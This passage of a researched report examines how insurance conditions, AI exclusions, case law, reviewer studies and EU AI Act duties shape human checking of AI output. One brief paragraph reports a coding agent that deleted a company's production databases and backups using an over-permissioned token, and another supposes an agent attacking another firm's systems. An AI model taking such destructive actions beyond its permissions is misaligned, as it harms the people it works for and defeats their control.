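| February | February | No, both came before the breach |
| February | April | No, the cause came before the breach |
| April | April | Yes, subject to section 11 |
| April | July | Probably, because the cause arose during the gap |
| July | July | No, if the retailer has put the breach right |

The fourth case is arguable, because section 10 also preserves the insurer's liability for losses that occur after the remedy. The fifth depends on what counts as a remedy. A daily sample must be done by a deadline, and under the Act a missed deadline is remedied once the risk is again essentially what the parties originally contemplated. If an update made the chatbot worse in April, and the retailer restarts sampling on 1 June but doesn't correct the fault until 20 June, the insurer could argue that cover resumed only on 20 June.

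For a loss in April, the retailer has to show that the missed samples could not have increased the risk. Suppose that from 1 April the chatbot tells customers they have 60 days to return goods instead of 30, and makes this mistake in 1% of its answers. A sample of 50 answers on the first day would have had a 40% chance of including the mistake, and daily samples over five working days would have had a 92% chance. The insurer can therefore refuse a claim over an answer given on 20 April. If a customer received the wrong answer within minutes of the fault starting, no sample could have revealed the fault in time, and the insurer has to pay. The retailer would need logs to prove when the fault began.

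Rare mistakes are harder for the retailer. If an error affects one answer in 100,000, a sample of 50 answers a day would include it about once in eight years. Sampling would almost certainly have missed it, but that does not show that the breach could not have increased the risk. According to the official notes, the breach need not have caused the loss, so the insurer could probably refuse this claim as well.

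Section 11 helps the retailer most when the loss is unrelated to the chatbot's answers. If the policy also covers data theft, and a criminal uses a stolen password to copy customer records, the insurer must pay even though the retailer was in breach at the time, because reading the chatbot's answers would not have prevented the theft.

The form of the promise can change all of these results. If the retailer only stated on its application that it sampled daily, section 9 prevents the insurer from turning that statement into a strict condition, and the parties can't agree otherwise. If the statement was untrue, the insurer may have a separate remedy for misstatement. If the policy merely required reasonable care in monitoring, the insurer would have to prove recklessness. An insurer might also try to limit the cover to "chatbots that a person samples daily" and argue that section 11 doesn't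 apply because this defines the whole risk. A court might not accept that, since sampling is plainly meant to reduce one kind of loss.

In all these cases, the insurer has to learn that the sampling stopped. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature without developing verification methods that would have let underwriters control risk as well as price it. An AI insurer that waits for a claim before asking for the sampling log has the same problem. By then customers have lost money, and they may not get it back if the insurer refuses to pay and the retailer can't. An insurer that collected the log every month would notice the gap in early April, when the retailer could still restart its checks.

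## Exclusions and refused claims when nobody checked the output

A firm can meet every condition of its policy and still get no payout, because the policy excludes losses that involve AI or covers only work that people did. Some exclusions apply however carefully the firm checked the AI's output. Others apply only if it didn't check, which gives it a reason to keep checking.

### Exclusions that apply whatever the firm did

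General liability insurance pays when a business injures somebody, damages property or causes certain other harms, such as defamation. Forms that the Insurance Services Office introduced in January 2026 let US insurers exclude claims involving generative AI. CG 40 47 excludes all these kinds of AI claims, while CG 40 48 excludes only those for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 35 08 excludes AI claims for injuries and property damage from the cover for a firm's products and completed work. Insurers can choose whether to add CG 40 47 to a policy, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from the Big “I”, an association of insurance agents.

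CG 35 08, in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes any injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, with no exception for output that a person reviewed. Courts read this phrase broadly and require only a causal connection, according to Crawford's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). If the retailer in HSB's dishwasher example had a general liability policy that included CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse the claim even if an engineer had read the chatbot's instructions and missed the fault.

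The insurer Berkley has written a broader, "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and officers, professional errors, and the management of benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reprints the wording, which excludes claims over the use of AI "by any person or entity", not only by the insured. The examples include promises made by a chatbot, so the exclusion would apply to a dispute like Air Canada's. They also include a failure to detect content that somebody else made with AI, so an accountant who accepted a client's AI-forged invoice could lose cover without having used AI.

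Berkley's list also includes inadequate AI policies, procedures and training. A firm with excellent procedures for human oversight would still lose its cover for an AI error, because the exclusion already removes every claim arising out of the use of AI.

Hamilton Select, another insurer, excludes professional claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI, according to National Law Review. Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* warns that an insurer could use similar wording to refuse a claim about a firm's professional work because the firm had used AI for its marketing.

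Blanket exclusions of AI errors leave a firm with the whole cost of an error, so it has as much reason to check as it would without insurance. But even a firm that checks everything has no cover, so a rare error could still bankrupt it.

### Exclusions that depend on checking

An exclusion that applied only to unchecked output would give a firm both cover and a reason to check. In the earlier payments example, the AI's mistakes cost $2.00 per payment on average, and a $0.50 human review prevents $1.60 of that. With no deductible, and leaving out the premium, the firm's expected costs per payment are:

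| Cover for the AI's mistakes | With review | Without review | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover, no exclusion | $0.50 | $0.00 | Stops reviewing |
| None, because of a blanket exclusion | $0.90 | $2.00 | Reviews |
| Full cover, but only for reviewed payments | $0.50 | $2.00 | Reviews |

The exclusion for unreviewed payments gives the strongest incentive to review, because review saves the firm $1.50 per payment, compared with $1.10 under the blanket exclusion. This kind of exclusion can also cause too much review. If a chatbot gets 1.1% of its answers wrong and each error costs $50, reviewing an answer costs $0.50 but prevents only $0.44 of losses on average. A firm that loses all its cover by not reviewing would still review, because it would otherwise bear an average loss of $0.55 per answer.

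Exclusions of this kind for AI are still mostly a prediction. National Law Review expects that some insurance policies may soon exclude breaches of AI governance policies. If that covers a firm's own rules, the exclusion could discourage firms from having any. A firm that requires a manager to approve every refund could lose cover when the manager skips one, while a firm with no such rule would have nothing to breach. An insurer could avoid this problem by setting the minimum rules itself.

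Softening a blanket exclusion can also reward checking. Crawford advises businesses to negotiate narrower wording or carve-backs, which are exceptions that restore some cover. Adding a carve-back to a form like CG 40 47 for output that a qualified employee had approved would give businesses a reason to keep reviewing.

### Two cyber-insurance disputes over missing safeguards

Cyber insurers have already refused claims because a policyholder allegedly lacked safeguards it had promised. In 2013 a data breach at Cottage Health, a Californian hospital group, exposed about 32,500 confidential medical records. Business Insurance (2015) reported that the group settled the patients' class action for $4.1 million, and that its insurer, Columbia Casualty, agreed to fund the settlement but reserved the right to dispute it. Columbia sued on 7 May 2015 to get its money back, according to Manatt's *Recent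 Lawsuit Underscores Critical Lessons for Purchasers of Cyber Insurance*.

Columbia relied on an exclusion for "failure to follow minimum required practices". According to Inside Privacy's *Cyber Insurer Seeks to Void Data Breach Coverage*, the exclusion applied to a failure "to continuously implement" the controls Cottage had described in its application. Columbia also alleged that Cottage had misstated its practices, for instance by claiming it regularly checked for security patches.

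The court never decided whether the exclusion applied. The policy required the parties to try mediation or a similar process before going to court, so the judge dismissed the case on 17 July 2015 and left Columbia free to sue later, according to the order in *Columbia Casualty Company v. Cottage Health System* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2015). Columbia may have sued again, since the Inside Privacy article calls the complaint recent and a mailing list run by Risk Based Security apparently reposted the article in June 2016. How the dispute ended is unclear.

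Travelers got further in its case against International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. It issued ICS a cyber policy in April 2022, after ICS allegedly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Browne Jacobson's *Multifactor authentication* reports that after a ransomware attack in May, Travelers found that only the firewall had this protection, not the server. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports the insurer's claim that it would not have issued the policy if it had known.

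Travelers sued on 6 July, and the case ended on 26 August when ICS agreed to a judgment rescinding the policy, according to Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully*. The agreement made the policy void from the start and ruled out payment to anyone for past, present or future claims, Insurance Journal reported. ICS therefore lost its cover even for losses unrelated to authentication. Because ICS agreed to the judgment, the court didn't have to decide whether Travelers' allegations were true.

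An AI insurer could use the same argument against a firm that wrote on its application that an employee approves every payment, when employees did so in only one department. But a firm that reviewed every payment when it applied, and stopped six months later, would have made no false statement. Columbia's exclusion fits that situation better, because Cottage had to keep its controls in place for as long as the policy ran.

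### Whether unreviewed output is a professional service

An insurer may refuse a claim over unchecked AI output even if the policy never mentions AI. Professional liability policies cover mistakes in providing "professional services", and an insurer could argue that passing on a machine's answer without checking it doesn't count as a professional service. In *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI*, the risk manager of ALPS, which insures lawyers, makes this argument. If a lawyer relies on a false AI answer and can't show that she used the tool with reasonable care, an insurer could argue that she "simply chose to blindly rely on third-party technology". If she deliberately decided not to check, the policy's exclusion for intentional acts might also apply.

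Sean Burke, a broker at Jencap, expects insurers to take a similar position. In IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, he considers a case where a brief cites six fictitious cases and a court finds that the firm didn't adequately verify them. He thinks an insurer would treat this as "outside the construct of a legal service". He also says that the vast majority of law firms' policies have no express AI exclusion, and that underwriters intend to cover claims where firms used AI appropriately.

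The law firm LGWM takes the opposite view in *AI Hallucinations and Legal Malpractice*. Most lawyers' policies cover negligent acts and omissions in legal work, and failing to verify an AI's citations closely resembles negligent research. The insurer's duty to defend the lawyer generally depends on what the client alleges, so a complaint about careless use of AI could trigger that duty before anyone has established what happened.

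LGWM seems to have the better argument about briefs. A lawyer who signs a trainee's draft without reading it is careless, and malpractice insurance exists to pay for carelessness. The client hired the lawyer, who filed the brief. Deciding not to check a citation is also not the same as intending to harm the client, though coverage would depend on how the policy defines an intentional act.

The insurer's argument is stronger when no professional took part. ALPS gives the example of a law firm that lets a chatbot make legal judgements for the public without a lawyer supervising it. An insurer could argue that no lawyer provided a service, and also rely on the usual exclusion for unauthorised practice of law. A firm that wants to keep this cover has a reason to have a lawyer read the answers.

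Some other claims may be covered only if supervision was poor. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, considers an AI agent that attacks another company's systems. Professional cover generally requires a wrongful act by the business that operates the agent, so the claimant would probably have to show that the business failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the attack. The lack of supervision would then bring the claim within the policy, whereas under ALPS's argument it would take the claim outside.

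Some consequences remain with the professional either way. In September 2025, a California court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 over an appeal containing 21 fake quotations from ChatGPT. LGWM notes that policies may exclude fines and sanctions. They also mostly exclude dishonesty. A lawyer who promptly corrects a false citation probably keeps her cover, but one who insists that the cited case exists may lose it. This encourages lawyers to admit errors they discover, but gives them little extra reason to look for errors before filing.

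LGWM knows of no reported appellate decision on whether lawyers' policies cover AI hallucinations. Chubb treats the question as open too, since it tells buyers to check whether an AI error falls within the policy's definition of "professional services".

### An AI scribe's mistake

National Law Review describes a case in which an AI scribe, software that writes up notes of a doctor's consultation, invents a critical detail. The doctor doesn't catch it, and a fatal misdiagnosis follows.

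If the doctor read the note and missed the error, this is an ordinary malpractice claim, and the doctor's professional liability policy should pay. If the note automatically fills in a prescription or determines how urgently the emergency department treats the patient, with no person involved, National Law Review leaves open whether professional cover still applies, because that depends on the policy's exact wording.

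The hospital could reply that a person decided to let the notes trigger orders, and that this decision was part of providing care. However, according to Francis-Pike and colleagues, a 2025 report by the Lloyd's Market Association found that underwriters may be willing to cover a person's failure to spot an error in an AI's output, but not a fault in the insured's own systems. An underwriter who took this view would probably treat the automatic order as a system fault.

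Other policies may not fill the gap:

| Policy | Doctor misses the error | No human involved |
|---|---|---|
| Professional liability | Should pay | Uncertain |
| Professional liability with Hamilton's AI exclusion | Probably refuses | Probably refuses |
| General liability | Refuses, because it excludes professional services | Refuses for the same reason |
| Cyber | Unlikely to pay, but wordings vary | Unlikely to pay, but wordings vary |
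| The AI vendor's professional policy | May pay, up to any cap in the vendor's contract | May pay, up to any cap in the vendor's contract |

Cyber insurance may also fail to cover damage that an AI agent causes without an attacker, because cyber policies usually assume an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, leaving it with a three-month-old copy. The agent had used a valid access token with too many permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

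In the scribe example, a doctor who opens the note and signs it without reading it might be in a better position with her insurer than a hospital that openly automated the step, even though the patient would be no safer.

### Whether the threat of refusal works

Firms will check output to avoid a refused claim only if they expect the insurer to refuse it. In the payments example, a firm whose cover excludes unreviewed payments saves $0.50 per payment by skipping review, but risks bearing an expected loss of $2.00. It will skip review if it thinks the insurer would refuse fewer than one claim in four.

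Firms have little evidence for such an estimate. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, noted in July 2026 that no leading case had yet tested how courts would interpret the new AI exclusions. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers are also narrowing cover through definitions and revised forms, and that firms may notice only when they make a claim. By then, they have decided how much of the AI's output to check.

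It is unclear whether any insurer has paid or refused a claim under an AI liability policy, or refused any claim because a firm had stopped checking its AI. Riskified routinely pays for chargebacks, but Armilla uses hypothetical losses to explain its cover, and Cowbell's policy isn't on sale yet.

American courts also make it harder to refuse claims by reading exclusions narrowly, resolving ambiguities in favour of cover and requiring the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies (McGuireWoods, *Insurance Claims Deserve Better Than an Algorithm's Opinion*, 2026). An insurer that excluded unreviewed payments would therefore have to prove that nobody reviewed the payment, perhaps from the firm's own logs. Microsoft's copyright commitment instead puts the burden of proof on the customer.

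A broad definition of AI can also work against the insurer. National Law Review suggests that if the definition covers predictive text, a policyholder could argue that the exclusion is ambiguous. An exclusion for payments above $5,000 that no employee approved would be much harder to challenge as ambiguous.

Insurers also have commercial reasons to limit exclusions and refusals. McMullin expects some to avoid broad exclusions because these would make their policies less attractive, and to charge more for AI risks instead. Stewarts predicts that brokers and policyholders would fiercely resist AI exclusions in cyber policies. An insurer known for refusing claims would presumably lose customers too. These pressures protect careful firms from unfair refusals, but they also give careless firms less reason to fear that a claim will be refused.

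When insurers refuse a claim, customers may suffer for the firm's carelessness. Suppose a bookkeeper's AI files tax returns at outdated rates, and the bookkeeper owes the clients $300,000 but has only $50,000. If the insurer refuses the claim because nobody reviewed the returns, the clients lose $250,000. The threat of refusal also gives a firm this small less reason to check, because it can't lose more than the $50,000 it has.

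Columbia's approach in the Cottage case was better for the injured patients, because it funded their settlement and then tried to recover the money from the hospital group. If the bookkeeper's insurer did the same, the bookkeeper would still lose $50,000 and have the same reason to check, but the clients would receive the full $300,000. The insurer would bear the remaining $250,000, which would give it a strong reason to find out beforehand whether anyone was reviewing the returns.

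If insurers refuse claims when nobody reviewed the output, firms may also keep a reviewer in name only. Suppose a firm has an employee click "approve" on each payment without reading it, at a cost of $0.05 per payment. The firm saves $0.45 per payment compared with a real review and appears to have met the insurer's requirement. If the employee catches nothing, the insurer's expected payout rises from $0.40 to $2.00 per payment. Every payment is logged as approved, so the insurer would have to test the employee to discover the problem, for instance by adding some payments with deliberate errors and counting how many she rejects.

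## Whether required human review finds errors

An employee who reads every payment before approving it can still miss errors or reject correct payments. Requiring human review as a condition of insurance lowers losses only if reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil.

Suppose an AI gets a share q of its outputs wrong. Reviewers catch a share r of these errors, but they also wrongly change a share w of the correct outputs. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review raises accuracy by

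qr - (1-q)w.

The chatbot example in earlier sections left out w, the share of correct answers that a reviewer makes wrong. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors fixes 1.6 answers in every hundred. If she also spoils 1.6% of the correct answers, she adds nearly as many errors as she fixes.

### Recruiters who did worse than their AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment, run before today's chatbots, in which he hired 181 professional recruiters to judge whether job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Each recruiter judged 44 applications. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answer for each. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them how accurate it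 was. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

These results cover the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for recruiters with AI are the average without AI plus the estimated effect of AI.

| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
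| No AI | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

The study is famous for finding that people can do better with a worse AI, because they stop paying attention when the AI is very good. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. But their decisions were correct only one percentage point more often, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap was clearer (p ≈ 0.05) on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were. In the published figures, recruiters with high-quality AI scored about two points higher than those with no AI, although that difference could also be chance. The figures therefore don't support the claim in a popular book by Ethan Mollick, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, that recruiters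 with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none.

An insurer should care more about how the recruiters compared with the AI working alone. Recruiters given the 85% accurate AI were right 11 percentage points less often than the AI itself, so they must have overturned more good recommendations than bad ones. An insurance policy that required them to review the AI's decisions would have raised the error rate from 15% to about 26%. Even recruiters who knew their AI was almost never wrong made the wrong decision about 15% of the time.

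More experienced recruiters benefited less from the near-perfect AI. They gained 11 points over similar recruiters without AI, while less experienced recruiters gained about 17. The experienced recruiters seem to have trusted their own judgement more, which helped them with the 75% AI and hurt them with the better ones. A condition that "a qualified person" must review the output could therefore do harm if the AI is better than that person.

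The experiment put human reviewers at a disadvantage by showing them only a short application drawn from the kind of data used to build the AI, so they probably had little information that the AI lacked. By contrast, an employee at a car dealership who knows that the loan balance isn't the car's value can catch an error that the chatbot can't detect.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered many experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people outperformed the AI, and to reduce accuracy where the AI outperformed people. AI has improved since those experiments, so it probably outperforms people more often now. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite the meta-analysis in *Keeping an Eye on AI* when they warn that human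 overseers can fail to detect wrong outputs or to intervene effectively.

### Whether reviewers keep their skill

Gaube and colleagues also describe *handover*, in which people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. An insurer that counts on this fallback depends on staff still being able to do the work without the AI.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795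 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause, according to Fortune (2025). But the study was not randomized. According to the review, different patients, seasonal variation or an existing trend could also explain the fall, and the study covered only one country. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

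A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
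|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their figure was higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared in an analysis that allowed for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse after using the AI and three got better. With so few doctors, the trial could have missed a real change. Its interval for the experienced group runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise.

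The two studies also measured different things. Budzyń's doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital more than an insurer, because a firm whose AI fails needs its staff to take over the same day. Skill loss may also depend on how people learned the work. In a retrospective study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees taught with detection software performed better in later colonoscopies.

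A modest loss of skill among reviewers can be expensive for an insurer, which pays for the errors they miss. In the chatbot example, errors would cost $100,000 a year without review. Reviewers who catch 80% of them let $20,000 through, and an insurer with a 60% share pays $12,000. Suppose the catch rate fell by about a fifth, as detection did in the Polish study, to 63%. Then $37,000 would get through, and the insurer would pay $22,200, an increase of 85%. Nobody has shown that people who check chatbot answers lose skill at this rate, so the example shows only how sensitive the insurer's payout is to a loss of skill.

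### Testing the reviewers

The cheapest evidence of review is a log of who approved each output and when. It can show that nobody reviewed anything for a month, but not how carefully reviewers read the outputs.

The time spent on each item is a little more informative. An employee who approved 400 invoices in ten minutes spent an average of a second and a half on each. An insurer could set a minimum time, but people can leave a page open without reading it, and spending longer doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters using the 85% accurate AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, but did much worse than the AI alone.

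Override rates, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, become useful once the insurer knows the AI's error rate from a labelled sample. If 2% of 100,000 answers a year are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors should change at least 1,600 answers. If they change only 300, they can't be catching more than 15%. Without the labelled sample, a falling override rate could mean that the AI has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking. A high rate doesn't show that reviewers are finding errors either, because they may be changing correct answers.

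Planted errors measure the catch rate directly. The insurer, or an auditor working for it, slips outputs that it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work and counts how many they catch. Suppose they catch 30 out of 50. The estimated catch rate is 60%, and its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069.

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, or roughly 46% to 74%. In the chatbot example, where review costs $50,000 a year, this is what the result means:

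| Catch rate | Loss that review prevents | Loss that gets through | Insurer's 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as the firm claimed | $80,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| 74%, top of the interval | $74,000 | $26,000 | $15,600 |
| 60%, the estimate | $60,000 | $40,000 | $24,000 |
| 46%, bottom of the interval | $46,000 | $54,000 | $32,400 |

The insurer can reject the firm's claim, because reviewers who really caught 80% of errors would catch 30 or fewer out of 50 only about once in a thousand tests. It can then justify a higher premium or insist on better review. But the test is too small to show whether the review is worth its cost, which requires a catch rate above 50%. If the reviewers had caught the same 60% of about 95 planted errors, the confidence interval would have excluded 50%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 370 planted errors.

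Fifty planted errors are also enough to detect a serious loss of skill among the reviewers as a group. By the sample-size formula used for accuracy triggers, about 40 give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 63%. If five people share the 50 errors, each sees only ten, and the group's catch rate may look average even if one reviewer is excellent and another reads nothing.

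The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because catching an obvious fake, such as a $999,999 payment to "Test Supplier", wouldn't show that reviewers can find realistic errors. Bauer also notes that an audit that runs on the same AI models as the firm's own system shares their blind spots. An insurer that asked a chatbot to invent the errors might therefore miss the kinds that the firm's chatbot makes. Somebody also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before money leaves the account or a customer reads them.

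The auditor must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 50 planted errors but make the firm's AI useless. Checking a sample of the outputs that reviewers changed would show how often the changes were justified.

### Why an insurer might not test

Bauer, whose model of professional firms appeared earlier, shows how insurance can erode the skill of a firm's staff even if nobody decides to stop checking. The more of its liability to clients a firm passes on to an insurer, the less it gains from having skilled staff. If the firm has promised clients compensation of D, the gain falls with the share passed on at the rate

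tD[λx + (1+λ)(1-m)(b-x)].

Here t is the chance that the AI makes an error that a client could prove if the staff missed it, and λ is the insurer's mark-up on expected claims. Skilled staff miss a share x of the AI's errors. The insurer learns x through an audit with probability m, and otherwise assumes that the staff miss a share b.

The first term in the brackets comes from the insurer's mark-up, which raises the price of the promise for a skilled firm however well the insurer audits. The second is the subsidy that skilled firms pay to careless ones under a standard rate, and a perfect audit (m = 1) removes it. In Bauer's main scenario, skilled staff miss 16% of errors, but an insurer that sets one rate for the profession assumes that staff miss 49%.

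With Bauer's scenario values, insurance cover reduces the reward for skill by 0.068 without audits, in the model's own units, by about 0.040 with audits that succeed 45% of the time, and by 0.006 with perfect audits. Perfect audits remove most of the effect, but the proportion depends on the assumed values, of which Bauer says "None is an estimate." The preprint is purely theoretical, and Bauer acknowledges that no study has measured how a reviewer's catch rate depends on how much she practises, the relationship most important to the model.

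In the model, an insurer left to itself also won't pay for audits, because an audit costs money and its result forces the insurer to charge skilled firms a lower premium. The firm and the insurer together would gain from some auditing, and clients would gain more. Bauer proposes a standard for documenting or disclosing how carefully an insurer checks, so that a firm with good reviewers could pay for an audit that proves it.

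This prediction depends heavily on who buys the cover. In Bauer's analysis, only skilled firms make the promise, so an audit never uncovers an unskilled one. Actual insurers have both skilled and unskilled clients, and could use an audit to decide whom to charge more or turn away. In the chatbot example, an insurer that expected human review would save $48,000 a year if an audit kept the firm from dropping it. Even at $20 each to write and track, fifty planted errors would cost only $1,000. For a small firm that pays a few hundred dollars in premium, they might cost more than the whole policy.

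### Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases

When the AI is more accurate than its reviewers, a condition that requires them to review everything can raise costs and reduce accuracy. The usual response is to have people review only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. In the basic model, this can make review cheaper. When reviewers' own mistakes are counted, this selection can also determine whether review improves accuracy at all.

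Suppose the reviewers who caught 60% of the planted errors also introduce errors into 1% of the correct answers they see. The AI gets 2% of its answers wrong and, as before, a quarter of the answers contain three-quarters of the errors. Each wrong answer costs $50, and each review costs $0.50.

| Answers reviewed | Errors fixed per 100 | Correct answers spoiled per 100 | Loss prevented per review |
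|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1.2 | 0.98 | $0.11 |
| The doubtful quarter | 3.6 | 0.94 | $1.33 |
| The other three-quarters | 0.4 | 0.99 | -$0.30 |

Reviewing the doubtful quarter of answers is well worth the cost, but reviewing the rest makes those answers worse even if the reviewers work for free. Reviewing every answer costs far more than it saves, so an insurance policy that required human approval for all of them would make the firm waste money. With 60% cover, the firm saves $0.53 for each doubtful answer it reviews, which is barely more than the review costs. If reviewers became slightly more expensive, the firm might stop checking those answers, so a condition limited to them would still do some good.

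The reply depends on how well the method finds doubtful cases. If the flagged quarter contained half of the errors instead of three-quarters, reviewing it would prevent $0.72 per answer. The review would still be worthwhile, but an insured firm would keep only $0.29 of that and stop reviewing. If the flags were no better than chance, the figure would be $0.11 again. An AI can also be confidently wrong, as when it repeats an out-of-date returns policy, and these errors would all be in the unreviewed three-quarters. The firm therefore still needs a labelled sample of the unflagged answers. The sample wouldn't prevent the first wrong answer, but it would show that the flags are missing errors.

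Dell'Acqua told the recruiters that their AI made its mistakes on close calls, but those with the 85%-accurate AI still did worse than the AI alone. The recruiters had to decide on every candidate, though, and he didn't test what would have happened if the AI had decided the clear cases and left them only the close ones.

Selective review also leaves a firm with fewer people to take over if the AI fails. Reviewing a quarter of the answers takes about a quarter of the staff. If the AI fails completely and people have to answer every customer, the firm lacks most of the workers it needs, however good the remaining ones are at catching errors. An insurer that is counting on staff to take over would have to ask about spare capacity separately, because it could not detect the shortage from an override log or a planted-error test.

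## Legal duties to oversee AI that insurance does not remove

An insurance policy is a contract between a firm and its insurer, so it can't release the firm from duties to customers, courts or regulators. If the firm breaches one of these duties, its insurer may pay the damages but often can't pay a fine.

### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to how risky its use is. It imposes duties of human oversight on deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people's credit. The text in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires these deployers to:

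- assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- follow the vendor's instructions for use, and monitor the system on the basis of those instructions;
- keep the system's automatic logs, where the deployer controls them, for at least six months;
- suspend use, and tell the vendor and the authorities without undue delay, if they have reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

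A deployer can breach most of these duties before anyone suffers a loss. A recruitment agency that leaves oversight to an assistant who isn't allowed to reject the AI's rankings would be in breach even if the rankings were excellent. The agency also can't hand the duty to its insurer. Software like Harbor's, which monitors a client's AI agents, might help a deployer comply, but the deployer would still have to answer to the authorities.

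The duty to suspend an AI system starts only when the deployer has reason to suspect a danger, and a firm that doesn't read the system's output is less likely to have one. This ignorance helps the insured under the "reasonable precautions" clauses in English insurance policies, but it does little to protect a deployer under Article 26, because failing to monitor the system is already a breach.

Article 26 doesn't require anyone to read every output. The vendor, which the Act calls the provider, specifies the oversight measures, and the deployer decides how to staff them. Where an AI is more accurate than its reviewers, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, a deployer could probably comply by checking only samples and doubtful cases, if the vendor's instructions allow it. But it must still have somebody competent in charge, however good the AI becomes.

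Proving oversight may be the harder part. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warns that firms tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it demonstrates oversight. The Commission plans separate guidelines on deployers' duties, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, and these may clarify how much evidence a firm needs.

Some deployers must also write an assessment before they start using an AI system, covering the risks to people's rights and how they will carry out human oversight. Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, applies this duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance.

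### Penalties and dates

A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Article 99 in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. For small and medium-sized firms, and for the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a small firm with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000.

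These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Systems already in service before those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment agency that installs a CV-sorting tool in 2026 may therefore have no Article 26 duties in 2030 if the tool's design has not changed significantly. The exemption gives the agency a reason to avoid a major upgrade, even one that would reduce errors.

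### Why most chatbots fall outside Article 26

Annex III lists particular uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education and essential services. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It doesn't include answering customers' questions about fares, returns or opening hours. The Commission gives chatbots as an example of AI with a "transparency risk", meaning that people should know they are dealing with a machine.

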